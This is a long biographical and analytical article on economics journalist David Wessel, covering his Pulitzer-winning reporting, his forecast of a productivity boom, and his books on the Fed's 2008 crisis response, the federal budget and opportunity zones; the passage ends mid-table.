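# David Wessel: economics journalist and director of the Hutchins Center at Brookings

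## From local newspapers to economics editor of The Wall Street Journal, 1975–2013

David Wessel is an American economics journalist. He worked for The Wall Street Journal for 30 years, finally as economics editor, and since December 2013 he has directed a centre for economic policy at the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington. His Brookings biography lists two New York Times best-sellers, one on the central bank's response to the 2008 financial crisis and one on the federal budget, and frequent appearances on National Public Radio. People read him for plain accounts of decisions that officials make in technical language and that affect everybody's mortgage rate, pay or tax bill.

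Readers need a few terms to follow his work. The Federal Reserve (the Fed) is the central bank of the United States, which sets short-term interest rates and lends to banks in a crisis. Monetary policy is a central bank's use of interest rates and asset purchases to steer inflation and employment. Fiscal policy is a government's decisions on taxing, spending and borrowing. Productivity growth is the yearly increase in an economy's output per hour worked, and over a lifetime it matters more to living standards than almost anything a central bank does. Output per hour doubles in about 35 years if it grows 2 percent a year, but takes about 70 years at 1 percent.

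Wessel graduated from Haverford College in Pennsylvania with a degree in economics in 1975 and went straight to work at the Middletown Press, a small Connecticut newspaper. Two years later he moved to the Hartford Courant. He left in 1980 to spend a year at Columbia University on a Knight-Bagehot fellowship, which lets working journalists study business and economics. In 1981 he joined The Boston Globe.

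### The Boston Globe series and the 1984 Pulitzer

Boston spent much of the 1970s fighting over court-ordered school desegregation. In 1983, a team of Globe reporters that included Wessel examined who held jobs in the city. Their series appears as "The Race Factor" in the University of Delaware Library's *List of Pulitzers for the Boston Globe* (1985).

The reporters began with four groups of people at the top of the city: the Vault, a club of its most powerful business leaders; the deans of Harvard; the heads of the construction unions; and the Globe's own senior editors. CommonWealth Beacon's *No Seat at the Table*, a look back from the 2013 mayoral race, recounts that all of them were white. The team also found that 2 percent of full-time faculty at 30 colleges and universities in the wider region were black, half the national share.

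The Globe returned to the series 34 years later, when Akilah Johnson's *Boston. Racism. Image. Reality* (2017) compared some of the 1983 findings with newer ones. In 1983, 4.5 percent of the area's black workers were officials or managers, and in 2015, 4.6 percent were. None of the Vault's 20 members in 1983 were black, nor were any of the 16 members of the group that succeeded it. Black unemployment had been about twice the white rate, and in 2014 it was still more than double.

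Some of these numbers are better evidence than others. An all-white boardroom is striking but weak evidence, because black workers made up only about 5 percent of Greater Boston's workforce in the early 1980s. A random draw of 20 names from that workforce would include no black workers more than a third of the time. The unemployment gap is much stronger evidence because it compares rates within each group, so it does not depend on the size of the black population. The share of black workers who held management jobs does not depend on it either, but that figure means little without the same figure for white workers.

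CommonWealth Beacon later supplied some of the missing data. It found that by 2012 black workers made up 9 percent of the region's workforce, 3 percent of its officials and managers, and 24 percent of its service workers. Federal officials use a more lenient measure, based on an estimate of how many people of each race are available for each type of job. By that measure, black workers were only slightly short of their expected share of top posts (3 percent against 3.6). But the estimate draws on surveys of workers, and people whom employers have kept out of management for years are unlikely to be counted as available managers, so the measure may understate the problem the Globe team was writing about.

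Local leaders promised in 1983 that things would improve. The measures above mostly did not improve, though both later articles describe a city more tolerant in its daily life. The series seems to have described the city accurately, but there is much less evidence that it changed who got hired.

The Pulitzer Prizes list the 1984 award under Local Investigative Specialized Reporting, a category for work within a newspaper's own area. Seven people shared it: Kenneth Cooper, Joan FitzGerald, Jonathan Kaufman, Norman Lockman, Gary McMillan, Kirk Scharfenberg and Wessel. The citation calls the series "a notable exercise in public service" and commends its scrutiny of the Globe itself. It credits the seven jointly and doesn't attribute any individual finding to Wessel. By then he had left the Globe for the Journal, which hired him for its Boston bureau in 1983.

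### Why the boardroom scandals came all at once

Wessel moved to the Journal's Washington bureau in 1987 and stayed there for the rest of his time at the paper, except for 1999–2000, when he was Berlin bureau chief. In 1998, during the decade's stock-market boom, he and his colleague Bob Davis published an optimistic book called *Prosperity*. He had returned from Berlin by the time the boom gave way to a series of corporate scandals. The energy trader Enron went bankrupt in December 2001. In June 2002 prosecutors charged the head of the conglomerate Tyco with tax evasion, and a jury convicted Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, of obstructing justice, a conviction the Supreme Court overturned in 2005.

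On June 20, 2002, Wessel published "Why the Bad Guys Of the Boardroom Emerged en Masse", a long analysis of whether executives had become more dishonest or people had simply started looking. It is the first of the ten winning stories that The Pulitzer Prizes reprint for the 2003 award, and because he wrote it alone, it shows well how he works.

The people he interviewed disagreed about how common the misconduct was. Treasury Secretary Paul O'Neill and Henry McKinnell, the chief executive of Pfizer, thought that a handful of companies had misbehaved and that Washington should punish them without rushing to rewrite the rules. Stanley Sporkin, who had run enforcement at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, the US stock-market regulator) in the 1970s, thought the problem was widespread. Peter Temin, an economic historian at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, agreed with Sporkin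 and thought Enron had merely gone further than everyone else.

Wessel looked for numbers to help him decide between them and found support for both. The SEC had opened 570 investigations in 2001, a ten-year high, but only ten more than in 1994. More than 150 companies a year had been correcting profits they had already reported, over three times the rate of the early 1990s but still only about one listed company in a hundred.

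The first of these figures is weaker evidence than it looks, because the number of cases a regulator opens depends on its capacity to look for them. In another of the winning stories, published that October, Jacob Schlesinger reported that the SEC's staff and budget had barely kept pace with inflation between 1995 and 1998, while company filings grew by 28 percent. The agency reviewed 18.5 percent of financial statements in 1995 and 11.9 percent in 1998. It last reviewed Enron's books thoroughly in 1997. Fraud could therefore have risen a good deal even though the number of investigations stayed flat.

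Wessel argued that the stock bubble had magnified habits already spreading through American business. Boards had come to reward executives with stock options, which are rights to buy the company's shares at a fixed price. An option on a million shares at $20 is worthless if the shares trade at $19 and yields $10 million if they trade at $30. Boards meant the options to give managers the same interests as shareholders, but they gave many managers a reason to push the price up just long enough to sell. The easiest way to do that was to make the next few quarters' profits look better than they were.

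Outside accountants, lawyers and Wall Street analysts should have caught this, but they also earned large fees by pleasing the managers they were supposed to check. Wessel thought their failure was the best reason not to blame everything on a few bad characters.

To explain the timing, he borrowed an idea from the economist John Kenneth Galbraith, who called the stock of undiscovered embezzlement at any moment the "bezzle". It grows in a boom, when money is plentiful and people are trusting, and shrinks after a crash, when people check the books. Scandals therefore surface together after a bubble bursts, even if the cheating went on for years beforehand. This explanation is persuasive but incomplete. Companies were already correcting their profits at the higher rate in 1999, before the Dow Jones index peaked in January 2000, which suggests that there was more cheating to find.

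The argument's weak point is that stock options were far more common than fraud. Wessel admitted that any of the chief executives in question could have refused, and he had no firm explanation beyond character for why some cheated and others did not. He built his case from interviews and examples, and did not test the theory by comparing companies that paid heavily in options with companies that did not. The argument still holds up well as an explanation of why the pressure was so widespread.

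The article included a table of 18 companies facing questions. For the telephone company WorldCom, the question was whether it had misclassified assets. Five days later, WorldCom announced that it had inflated its profits by $3.8 billion. It filed for bankruptcy in July, and at the end of that month President George W. Bush signed a law tightening the oversight of companies.

### What the rest of the Journal's staff found

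The other nine stories ran between August and December 2002, and several bear directly on the June analysis. On pay, Joann Lublin and Jared Sandberg described boards that lent money to their chief executives. Executives at 89 of 350 large companies owed their employers a total of almost $256 million in 2001, and WorldCom had separately lent its chief, Bernard Ebbers, $408 million. WorldCom's directors feared that the share price would fall if Ebbers sold his shares to pay off other debts, so the shares meant to align his interests with the company's had instead exposed the company to his personal finances.

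Ellen Schultz and Theo Francis searched hundreds of company filings for deferred pay, which executives leave with the company at a guaranteed return. They estimated that General Electric had paid its retired chief, Jack Welch, about $2.87 million through such a plan in 2001. To reach that figure, they had to combine the company's shareholder statement with an attachment to its annual report, a tax ruling and an SEC regulation. All of this was legal, so it fits awkwardly in a series about scandal, but it illustrates well how little shareholders could see.

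Dennis Berman, Julia Angwin and Chip Cummins explained the accounting most clearly. Two telephone companies with unused network capacity would sell each other capacity of equal value. Each immediately recorded its sale as revenue but recorded its purchase as an investment, which kept the cost out of the operating results that analysts watched. If each sold the other $100 million of capacity, both reported $100 million more in revenue, though neither was better off. Arthur Andersen had developed the method and advised clients on it. Including similar deals among internet and energy firms, the reporters put restated revenue since 1999 at more than $15 billion.

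WorldCom's fraud was cruder. The company paid fees to use other firms' telephone lines, an everyday running cost, and its finance department moved those fees into the accounts for long-term investment so they no longer reduced current profit. Susan Pulliam and Deborah Solomon reported how three of the company's internal auditors, Cynthia Cooper, Gene Morse and Glyn Smith, uncovered it. Morse searched the accounting system at night, partly because his downloads kept slowing the servers, and bought a CD burner with his own money in case someone destroyed the evidence. Andersen, the outside auditor, had refused to answer some of Cooper's questions. The story includes the sleeping watchdogs Wessel described, but also three people who did the watchdogs' job with less power and more to lose.

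Some of the reporting supports the other side of Wessel's June argument. Mark Maremont and Laurie Cohen found that more than $135 million of Tyco's money appeared to have benefited its chief, Dennis Kozlowski, including a $6,000 shower curtain. A spokesperson for Kozlowski disputed that he had misspent company funds. Former supervisors and others told Geeta Anand that four research institutions had pushed out Samuel Waksal, founder of the biotechnology company ImClone, over doubts about his work. The first of those departures was in 1974, so a stock bubble isn't needed to explain it.

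Schlesinger's article is the closest to Wessel's later specialty. It reconstructs five decisions by Washington to loosen its control over markets or not to tighten it. At a Fed meeting in September 1996, Governor Lawrence Lindsey urged his colleagues to consider restraining share prices while the bubble was still small. Chairman Alan Greenspan agreed that the bubble was a problem but feared that the available tools would cause a recession, and the Fed left interest rates alone. Two years later, Greenspan and Treasury Secretary Robert Rubin defeated an attempt by the regulator Brooksley Born to ask whether privately traded derivatives (contracts whose value depends on the price of something else) needed more supervision. Greenspan was still defending the unregulated market in September 2002, six years before the financial crisis that Wessel chronicled in *In Fed We Trust*.

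The Journal entered its stories for the Pulitzer in Public Service, but the jury moved them to Explanatory Reporting, where they won in 2003. The Pulitzer Prizes list the winner as "Staff", so there is no official headcount to compare with the seven in 1984. The ten stories carry the names of 17 reporters. Five of them, including Wessel, had attended the same graduate school, according to *2002*, a Columbia Journalism School page about its former students.

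### The Capital column

By the end of his time at the Journal, Wessel was economics editor and wrote Capital, a weekly column on the economy and the forces that shape living standards. The column let him look beyond the week's news, as he had in his reporting on boardrooms. He also continued to write books, publishing *In Fed We Trust* in 2009 and *Red Ink*, on the federal budget, in 2012. In December 2013 he left the paper's staff for Brookings.

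## The 1998 forecast of a 20-year boom driven by computers

Wessel wrote *Prosperity* with Bob Davis while both covered the national economy for the Journal. It came out in the spring of 1998 with the subtitle *The Coming 20-Year Boom and What It Means to You*. According to a review by David Levy (1998), a vice president at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, the book predicted that middle-class living standards would rise markedly for at least a generation and that income inequality would narrow. Davis and Wessel expected computers to make workers much more productive, community colleges to spread the gains, and world trade to add better-paid jobs.

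This was a bold prediction after 25 disappointing years. In *Prosperity* (1998), Davis and Wessel illustrated the disappointment by following two families in Chattanooga, Tennessee. In 1973 Dennis Kerley, a high school graduate, tended machines that wound nylon at a DuPont plant. His wife Ann stayed at home with their sons, and his pay alone brought them close to the median income for a married couple. As a boy he had lived in rented houses that sometimes had no hot running water, so he could see for himself that life had improved. The Blentlingers, who were in the middle of the middle class in the 1990s, had seen much slower progress.

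The difference between the two families reflected a slowdown in productivity growth. The authors put growth in output per hour at 2.7 percent a year between 1950 and 1973 and only about 1 percent a year afterwards.

In the same chapter, Davis and Wessel make fun of earlier optimists. In 1967, Fortune magazine predicted that wages would rise by 150 percent over the next 25 years, but pay and benefits together rose by 25 percent. The economist James Tobin thought the United States could end poverty by 1976. Davis and Wessel put a long-range forecast in their own subtitle even though they knew how wrong such forecasts can be.

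### The comparison with electricity

American businesses had been buying computers for decades, so the authors had to explain why productivity had gained so little from them. According to Kirkus Reviews (1998), they answered that firms take decades to learn how to work with new technology. General Motors spent billions of dollars on factory robots in the 1980s and soon lost about as much. They also argued that computers were still needlessly hard to use and that few firms had rebuilt their work around them.

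Electricity was the precedent. A steam-powered factory ran its machines from a central engine through shafts and belts, so each machine had to stand where they could reach it. Many owners at first replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and gained little. The larger gains came when they gave each worker a small motor, moved production onto a single floor and arranged the machines to follow the flow of materials. Workers who could start and stop their own machines also needed more training and different contracts. According to History News Network, productivity growth in American manufacturing jumped to more than 5 percent a year in the 1920s, four decades after electricity went on sale.

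The economic historian Paul David had made this comparison well known among economists. He and Gavin Wright returned to it in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (1999), where they saw signs that faster growth was coming.

Jeff Madrick argued against a computer-driven boom in The New York Review of Books in March 1998, in an essay on other books with a similar thesis. He pointed out that electricity had not raised productivity by itself, because assembly lines and new household appliances arrived alongside it. He also noted that productivity had grown faster during the long delay before electricity's gains appeared than it had since 1973. This is a good objection to using electricity to explain away those slow years, because a delay in one technology doesn't explain why everything else slowed down too. It is a much weaker objection to the claim that the gains from computers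 were still to come.

Madrick's other evidence came from Daniel Sichel, an economist at the Fed, who estimated how much businesses had invested in computers, software and the staff to run them, and what return they could plausibly have earned. If computers earned the same return as other investments, they added at most 0.31 percentage points a year to economic growth, or 0.15 points after allowing for how quickly they became obsolete. If the returns were unusually high, those figures rose to 0.61 and 0.51. Computers and software made up only 3 or 4 percent of the country's capital, whereas railroads had made up 15 to 18 percent in their heyday. So even on generous assumptions, computers looked too small a part of the economy to bring back the growth of the 1950s.

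That calculation measured what computers had contributed so far, so it was less useful for judging Davis and Wessel's prediction that firms would soon get more out of them.

### Who was supposed to gain

Much of the book is reporting from workplaces and colleges. The publisher's summary, in Bookwire's *Prosperity The Coming Twenty-Year Boom and What It Means to You* (1998), mentions an Allen-Bradley factory in Milwaukee where computer automation had raised workers' wages and given them skills they could take to other employers. Randy Kohrs had trained in respiratory therapy at a community college and escaped a string of minimum-wage jobs. Teresa Wooten had left a low-wage clothing factory in South Carolina and become a supervisor at a German-owned plant.

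These people illustrate different parts of the argument. Kohrs's training cost far less than a four-year degree, and if millions of others got similar training, employers would no longer have to pay such a large premium for scarce skills. Wooten's move illustrates the hope that foreign companies would build plants in the United States while American exporters hired more people. The authors also thought that better software would let less-educated workers do more demanding jobs, citing an Army tank whose simple controls allowed high school graduates to operate a complex laser range finder.

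Kohrs and Wooten show that such moves were possible, but reporters looking for people who have moved up will find them in any economy. Readers can't tell from these two stories how many others tried the same route and failed, or whether enough people could follow them to narrow the national pay gap.

The forecast also depended on the Fed, which could have cut a boom short by raising interest rates too early. Wessel covered the central bank for the Journal, and the book has a chapter on why Alan Greenspan would not stop the boom. Greenspan, too, believed that productivity was improving, and Wessel expected any successor to continue his policy. Levy wrote that the chapter was recommended reading for senior officers and directors at the Minneapolis Fed. The prediction held up well, at least for Greenspan. The Fed cut rates in 1998, and although it raised them from mid-1999, unemployment fell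 to about 4 percent in 2000.

Reviewers liked the book's reporting more than its forecast. Kirkus Reviews praised the research and sense of history but found the arguments "not always new and not always convincing". Stephen Ryan, a Washington lawyer writing in Route Fifty's *Book shows rosy future due to, or in spite of, IT* (1998), thought the authors were taking a risk, because another 20 good years on top of the 1990s would make the longest run of growth on record. Levy was more favorable and welcomed their advice that government should concentrate on raising productivity. Business Week named the book one of the year's ten best on business, according to *Bob Davis*, a speaker biography from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce.

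### Productivity surged, then slowed

Davis and Wessel were right about the timing, though the evidence for a turning point was thin when they were writing. Productivity had risen 2.25 percent in the previous 12 months, and Madrick could point to a similar burst in 1986 that had not lasted. This time the growth continued. Output per hour in nonfarm businesses grew by a little over 3 percent a year between 1998 and 2005, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, faster than in the postwar golden age.

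Sichel revisited the role of computers in 2000 with his Fed colleague Stephen Oliner, and they credited information technology with about two-thirds of the pickup in productivity growth in the late 1990s.

Then growth fell back to about 1.3 percent a year between 2005 and 2018. The average for the whole 20 years was about 2 percent, better than in the slow years but well short of the golden age. Revisions since 1998, including a decision to count software as investment, have also raised estimated growth for the slow years between 1973 and 1995 from about 1 percent a year to about 1.5.

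Small differences in the yearly rate add up over two decades. If output per hour grows at a rate *g*, it rises by (1 + *g*)²⁰ − 1 over 20 years:

| Yearly growth in output per hour | Rise over 20 years |
|---|---|
| 1.0 percent (the slow years, as the book reported them) | 22 percent |
| 1.5 percent (the slow years, after revisions) | 35 percent |
| 2.0 percent (actual growth, 1998–2018) | 49 percent |
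| 2.7 percent (the golden age, as the book reported it) | 70 percent |

An hour of work that produced $50 of goods and services in 1998 therefore produced about $74 in 2018, after inflation. It would have produced about $67 if productivity had kept growing at the slow years' rate, and $85 at the golden-age rate. The economy got less than half of the extra growth that a return to the golden-age rate would have brought.

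Whether that counts as a success depends on what the authors meant by a boom. The summaries by the publisher and reviewers give no target for productivity growth. If faster growth than in the slow years is enough, the forecast was right. But a "20-year boom" ought to mean something closer to 20 good years, and the country had about seven, followed by the worst recession since the 1930s. The economy grew by only about 2.2 percent a year between 1998 and 2018. Madrick had written that the slow-growth era wouldn't be over unless the economy grew by significantly more than 3 percent a year for quite a few years. It grew that fast for a few years at the end of the 1990s, but not over the period as a whole.

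Productivity growth had already slowed before the 2008 financial crisis, so the crisis can't explain all of the slowdown. One plausible explanation is that much of the gain from computers came from a change that offices could make only once. By about 2000, many workplaces had replaced paper catalogs and card indexes with networked computers, and they couldn't get the same saving again. If so, the comparison with electricity was useful for predicting how long the gains would take to arrive, but not how long they would last.

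### The middle class got much less of it

The prediction for the middle class was less accurate. Census Bureau figures show that median household income rose about 5 percent, from about $60,000 in 1998 to $63,200 in 2018, in 2018 dollars. It had dropped to about $56,000 by 2012, and most of the recovery came after 2014. If median income had risen as fast as output per hour, it would have reached about $89,000.

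That comparison overstates how much the middle class missed out. It uses household income rather than hourly pay, and the Census Bureau's measure leaves out employers' spending on health insurance, which grew quickly. The population also aged, and retired households usually have lower incomes. Measures that include benefits and subtract taxes show a larger rise. But the Census Bureau changed its survey questions during the 2010s, which picked up more income, so part of the 5 percent rise comes from better counting. Even with these adjustments, the period was not a second golden age for the middle class.

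The forecast was wrong about inequality, though it seemed right at first. Low-income workers' wages rose by about 8 percent after inflation over three years in the late 1990s, and The New York Review of Books reported that inequality was at last narrowing. But the Census Bureau's Gini index, which is 0 when every household has the same income and 1 when one household has all of it, rose from 0.456 in 1998 to 0.486 in 2018.

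Education did expand over the period, with the share of adults aged 25 and over holding at least a bachelor's degree rising from about 24 percent to 35 percent. But education could address only part of the problem. In an interview with Eve Gerber in *The best books on Income Inequality*, the journalist Timothy Noah distinguished the gap between more and less skilled workers from the gap between the top 1 percent and everyone else. He blamed the second gap on runaway executive pay and the growth of Wall Street, and community colleges can't do much about either. Wessel's own reporting on stock options in 2002 described part of the reason top incomes were growing faster than the rest.

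Davis and Wessel wrote that strong unions, a rising minimum wage and demand for less-skilled factory workers had supported the pay of low earners in the postwar golden age, while colleges produced enough graduates to limit the wage premium for a degree. Their forecast relied mainly on the colleges. But by 1998 unions represented only about a tenth of workers, down from a third. By the book's own account, then, even a full return of postwar productivity growth might not have brought back postwar pay.

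The prediction about trade is the hardest to judge because the summaries of the forecast give no figures for jobs or pay. Total employment grew by about 23 million between 1998 and 2018, but manufacturing employment fell from 17.6 million to 12.7 million. Imports, automation and two recessions all contributed to that fall, and some of the new jobs came from exporters and foreign-owned plants like Wooten's. Noah thought that trade with China had added to inequality starting in the late 1990s, when the book came out. The authors seem to have underestimated the losses, though nobody can say exactly how the losses compared with the gains.

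Noah also tracked down the Blentlingers for his own book on inequality. Their income had risen above the median, but they earned it in government jobs that had the security private employers had offered in the 1970s. Jim Blentlinger worked for the Tennessee Valley Authority, and his wife was a schoolteacher. The Authority, a federal power agency, had cut its Chattanooga workforce by nearly a fifth between 1990 and 1996. Noah thought the 1998 book's title was badly timed but its reporting was excellent.

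Wessel came close to conceding the point about inequality in January 2014. In a Fox News interview that Brookings quoted, he said that how poorly the middle class had fared was one of the most surprising things he had learned from covering the economy. "We didn't expect the gap between winners and losers" to widen so much, he said, and he agreed that growth was not trickling down. His "we" may have meant economists and journalists in general, but it certainly included him and Davis, who had forecast the opposite. Davis still has a good deal of faith in education, and in May 2026 he credited it with a small town's recovery in SCETV's *This Reporter Says Education, Not Trump Policies, Are Saving Small Town USA*.

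## Three books on how Washington makes economic policy

After the 20-year forecast in *Prosperity*, Wessel's next three books were about how a fairly small number of people in Washington make decisions that shape the economy. The first is about the officials who had to deal with the 2008 financial crisis.

### How the Fed came to lend to almost everyone

Central banks have long lent to sound banks whose depositors all want their money at once. In 2008, panic spread to firms that had no depositors. Investment banks paid for much of what they owned with very short-term loans, pledging their holdings as collateral. In calm times, a firm might borrow $98 against $100 of bonds. If nervous lenders would lend only $90, the firm had to find another $8 or sell bonds. Forced sales pushed prices down, which made lenders more nervous. Ben Bernanke, who had succeeded Greenspan as Fed chairman in 2006,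 described this spiral in *Reflections on a Year of Crisis* (2009).

The Fed could break the spiral by lending when nobody else would. The law let it lend to nearly anyone in "unusual and exigent" circumstances if the borrower gave good security. In *In Fed We Trust* (2009), Wessel recounts how Bernanke used that power. In March 2008 the Fed lent $30 billion to help JPMorgan Chase buy Bear Stearns, a failing investment bank. It later lent to other investment banks, the insurer AIG and even industrial companies such as General Electric. The Fed's holdings of loans and securities grew from $860 billion when Bernanke took office to more than $2.2 trillion at the end of 2008.

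Wessel thought this was necessary and gave Bernanke much of the credit. As a professor, Bernanke had studied the Great Depression and had criticized Japan's central bank for refusing to try anything that might fail. He eventually took his own advice. But Wessel also wrote that the Fed at first misjudged the housing bust, and that Bernanke deferred too much to Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson. Bernanke, Paulson and Timothy Geithner, who ran the New York Fed, explained their decisions so poorly that rumors spread. And because the Fed was doing so much, President Bush and Congress could put off unpopular measures that might have limited the damage.

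The book's subtitle calls the Fed "the fourth branch of government". Wessel worried that unelected officials had committed enormous sums without a vote, and he told PBS NewsHour it was striking that the country had depended on so few people. Bernanke called the phrase "a tremendous exaggeration" in a television interview that David Fettig (2009) quotes in *Who Do You Trust with Your Money?*, a review for the Minneapolis Fed. He pointed out that he reported to Congress and that Congress could change the Fed's powers. He was right, but Congress could not change them over a weekend, when the Fed made many of its biggest decisions. In 2010 Congress barred the Fed from making emergency loans to rescue a single firm and required it to get the Treasury secretary's approval for broader lending programs.

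Reviewers admired the reporting but disagreed about how close Wessel was to his subjects. The economist James Galbraith, in Washington Monthly's *Fed Up* (2009), called the book as good a first draft of history as anyone could hope for, but noted that Wessel treated all his main characters as upright public servants. A blogger at Econlib (2009) found it "too much of an insider's narrative". William Poole, a former president of the St. Louis Fed, complained more specifically that Wessel never asked whether lending to chosen markets worked better than buying more government bonds would have. Poole was right about this gap. The book shows that the Fed acted and that the system survived, but the Treasury was also putting capital into banks and the government was guaranteeing their debts, so readers can't tell from the narrative how much the Fed contributed.

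### Could the Fed have saved Lehman Brothers?

The insider complaint applies less to the chapter on Lehman Brothers, because Wessel caught the officials changing their story. Lehman was an investment bank twice the size of Bear Stearns, with many bad real estate loans. On Friday, September 12, 2008, Paulson and Geithner gathered the heads of Wall Street's largest firms and told them to help rescue Lehman without public money.

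Bank of America wanted someone else to take $25 billion to $30 billion of Lehman's bad assets. By Saturday the amount had risen to at least $65 billion, and the officials turned to the British bank Barclays. Rival firms agreed to cover part of the losses, and Wessel reports that Bernanke and Geithner expected the Fed to lend the rest if necessary. But the Fed and Treasury also insisted that Barclays guarantee Lehman's debts, which required a vote of Barclays shareholders. On Sunday the British regulator refused to waive the vote. Lehman filed for bankruptcy early Monday.

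Wessel called it "a colossal mistake" that the officials had come with no plan in case they couldn't find a buyer for Lehman. He also thought their explanations deepened the panic. On Monday Paulson said he had never considered using taxpayers' money, which Wessel says was untrue. Later that month Bernanke told Congress that the Fed and Treasury had "declined" to commit public funds, and that investors had had time to prepare. By the end of the year, both men and Geithner were saying that the law had left them no choice. Investors had seen the government rescue Bear Stearns, and two days after Lehman failed it rescued AIG with $85 billion, so they had little idea which firm it would save next.

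Bernanke has kept to the legal explanation ever since. He said in 2009 that Lehman's collateral "fell well short" of what it needed to borrow, whereas AIG had enough. At a 2018 event that Wessel's centre co-hosted, he repeated that the Fed had no authority to lend to Lehman. The Brookings Institution summarized the event in *Ten years after the financial crisis* (2018).

Laurence Ball, an economist at Johns Hopkins University, spent years checking this claim against Lehman's accounts and the records of two official investigations. In *The Fed and Lehman Brothers* (2016), he begins with an extreme case. Lehman's assets were worth about $570 billion, roughly the same as its debts. About $115 billion of those debts were unsecured and not due for at least a year. Even if every other creditor had demanded repayment at once, Lehman would have needed to borrow

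$570 billion − $115 billion = $455 billion,

and it could have pledged assets worth $115 billion more than that. Ball's estimate of what Lehman would really have needed to keep going for some weeks or months is much smaller, about $88 billion. It had at least $131 billion of assets of a kind that the Fed was already accepting from investment banks.

Ball also found no sign that officials had examined whether Lehman's collateral was adequate before they let the firm fail. When the commission investigating the crisis asked Bernanke how large the shortfall was, he didn't give a figure. The Fed refused to lend to Lehman's London brokerage but agreed a week later to lend to those of Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley. Ball concluded that Paulson had decided to let Lehman fail, partly because he feared more criticism over bailouts, and that the Fed had deferred to him although the law gave him no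 say.

In *The Lender of Last Resort and the Lehman Bankruptcy*, economists writing for Money and Banking doubted that Lehman was solvent, citing an estimate that its debts exceeded its assets by $100 billion to $200 billion. At the lower figure, its assets would only just have covered Ball's extreme case, and at the higher one they would have fallen far short. The economists also argued that a rescue would only have delayed the crisis, because by one measure American financial firms together lacked more than $900 billion of capital that July, and Lehman wasn't among the ten worst.

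This is a serious objection to the idea that a loan would have prevented the crisis, but a weaker defense of what officials said. The law at the time required good collateral but not solvency, and an insolvent firm can still own enough good bonds to secure a loan. If officials had refused because of a shortage of collateral, they should have been able to say how big the shortage was. Ball makes the stronger case about the reasons for the decision.

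Wessel reported the political pressure on Paulson and the changing explanations before either official investigation published its report. But he accepted that, without a buyer, the only alternative to bankruptcy was for the Fed to pay for a takeover. His book largely leaves out Ball's option of an ordinary secured loan, perhaps because the people he interviewed had not seriously considered it either.

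### A federal budget that mostly runs without a vote

The crisis left the government with enormous deficits, and Wessel's next book, *Red Ink* (2012), explained where the money went. He said in a Tax Policy Center press release that he wrote the book for people who knew the deficit was important but had never finished a Wall Street Journal article about it.

The book follows fiscal year 2011, which ended that September. The government spent about $3.6 trillion and collected $2.3 trillion, so it borrowed 36 cents of every dollar it spent. Individual income taxes brought in nearly half the revenue, payroll taxes, which help pay for pensions and health care for the old, brought in more than a third, and corporate income taxes brought in only about 8 percent. Social Security pensions and defense each took about a fifth of spending, and Medicare and Medicaid, the health programs, together took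 more than a fifth.

Nearly two-thirds of federal spending went out without an annual vote. Congress decides each year how much to give the armed forces, the national parks and the FBI, but a politician who promises to balance the budget by cutting government agencies is addressing only the smaller part of it. Spending on Social Security depends on how many people qualify, because the law promises each of them a pension. Medicare works in much the same way, and the government also has to pay interest on its debt. If Congress does nothing, most spending therefore continues and usually grows as the population ages.

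Wessel told much of this through people, mainly Leon Panetta, the defense secretary, who had worked on the budget as a congressman and White House official. One chapter, according to Michael Veselik's review, uses Panetta's career to explain how the deficit evolved. Other characters include Jacob Lew, the White House chief of staff, Representative Paul Ryan, and Douglas Elmendorf, who directed the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates for Congress what its decisions will cost. Kirkus Reviews called Panetta the book's hero because he had helped make the deals that led to the surpluses of the 1990s. Those surpluses also owed a lot to the productivity surge and the stock-market boom, so the choice of Panetta tilts the story a little and could easily leave a reader thinking that the main thing missing in 2012 was a few more people like him.

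Kirkus's reviewer thought Wessel gave readers the facts without telling them what to think. Daniel Mitchell (2013), a critic of big government, called the book an "establishment perspective" for people who had liked the 1990 budget deal, which raised taxes. Both descriptions are partly right, because Wessel recommended no plan but made clear that any solution would probably need higher taxes and large changes to benefit programs, a position many people on both sides reject.

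CBO figures for fiscal 2025 show how the budget has changed:

| | Fiscal 2011 | Fiscal 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Total spending | $3.6 trillion | $7.0 trillion |
| Share of spending that the government borrowed | 36 percent | about 25 percent |
| Share of spending without an annual vote, including interest | about 63 percent | about 74 percent |
| Net interest | $230 billion | about $970 billion |

The drop in borrowing is less reassuring than it looks because unemployment also fell, from about 9 percent in 2011 to a little over 4 percent in 2025, and deficits shrink by themselves as people return to work and pay taxes. Even in the fairly good times of 2025, the government borrowed a quarter of what it spent. Government spending has hardly changed as a share of the economy. It was about one dollar in four in the book, according to Library Journal, and about 23 percent in 2025.

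The biggest change since *Red Ink* is the cost of interest on the federal debt. Kirkus found Wessel least convincing on why deficits matter, and low interest rates made that question hard to answer for the next decade, because the government could carry a growing debt cheaply. Rates then rose sharply in 2022 and 2023, when the debt was much larger, and by 2025 interest cost more than defense. Washington never reached the deal that *Red Ink* pointed toward, and Congress passed large tax cuts in 2017 and 2025.

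### How a billionaire's idea became a tax break

Wessel's next book, *Only the Rich Can Play* (2021), is about opportunity zones, which the 2017 tax law created. These are census tracts (small areas that the Census Bureau uses for its statistics) where people receive tax breaks for investing their capital gains, the profits from selling things such as shares or buildings. The tax breaks were meant to draw private money into places that investors had ignored.

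Publishers Weekly reports that Wessel traces the idea to a Washington dinner in 2013. Sean Parker, a co-founder of Napster who had made a fortune from Facebook, paid for a new think tank, the Economic Innovation Group, to develop it. According to American Compass, he chose two Washington veterans, John Lettieri and Steve Glickman, to put it into practice. They easily won support from economists and politicians in both parties, since few people object to rich investors putting money into poor neighborhoods.

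Their most important ally was Tim Scott, a Republican senator from South Carolina who was helping to write the tax bill. Wessel told the story in the Brookings Institution's *Unpacking Opportunity Zones Tax Havens* (2021). In 2017 Scott criticized President Trump's remarks about a white nationalist rally in Charlottesville, Virginia. Trump invited him to the White House and asked how he could make amends, and Scott asked him to back the zones. The next day Trump told reporters that he supported whatever Scott was doing. The provision took up six of the bill's nearly 200 pages, according to OPB's *New book looks at Portland's opportunity zones* (2021), and Congress held no hearings on it.

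To see the size of the tax break, suppose an investor sells shares at a profit of $1 million, taxed at 23.8 percent, the top federal rate on capital gains. She can pay the tax and invest the rest wherever she likes. Or she can put the whole $1 million into an opportunity zone fund by the end of 2019, postpone the tax until 2026, and pay it on only 85 percent of the gain. If she keeps the investment for ten years, she owes no tax on its growth. Suppose also that the investment doubles over those ten years in both cases.

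| | Without the break | With the break |
|---|---|---|
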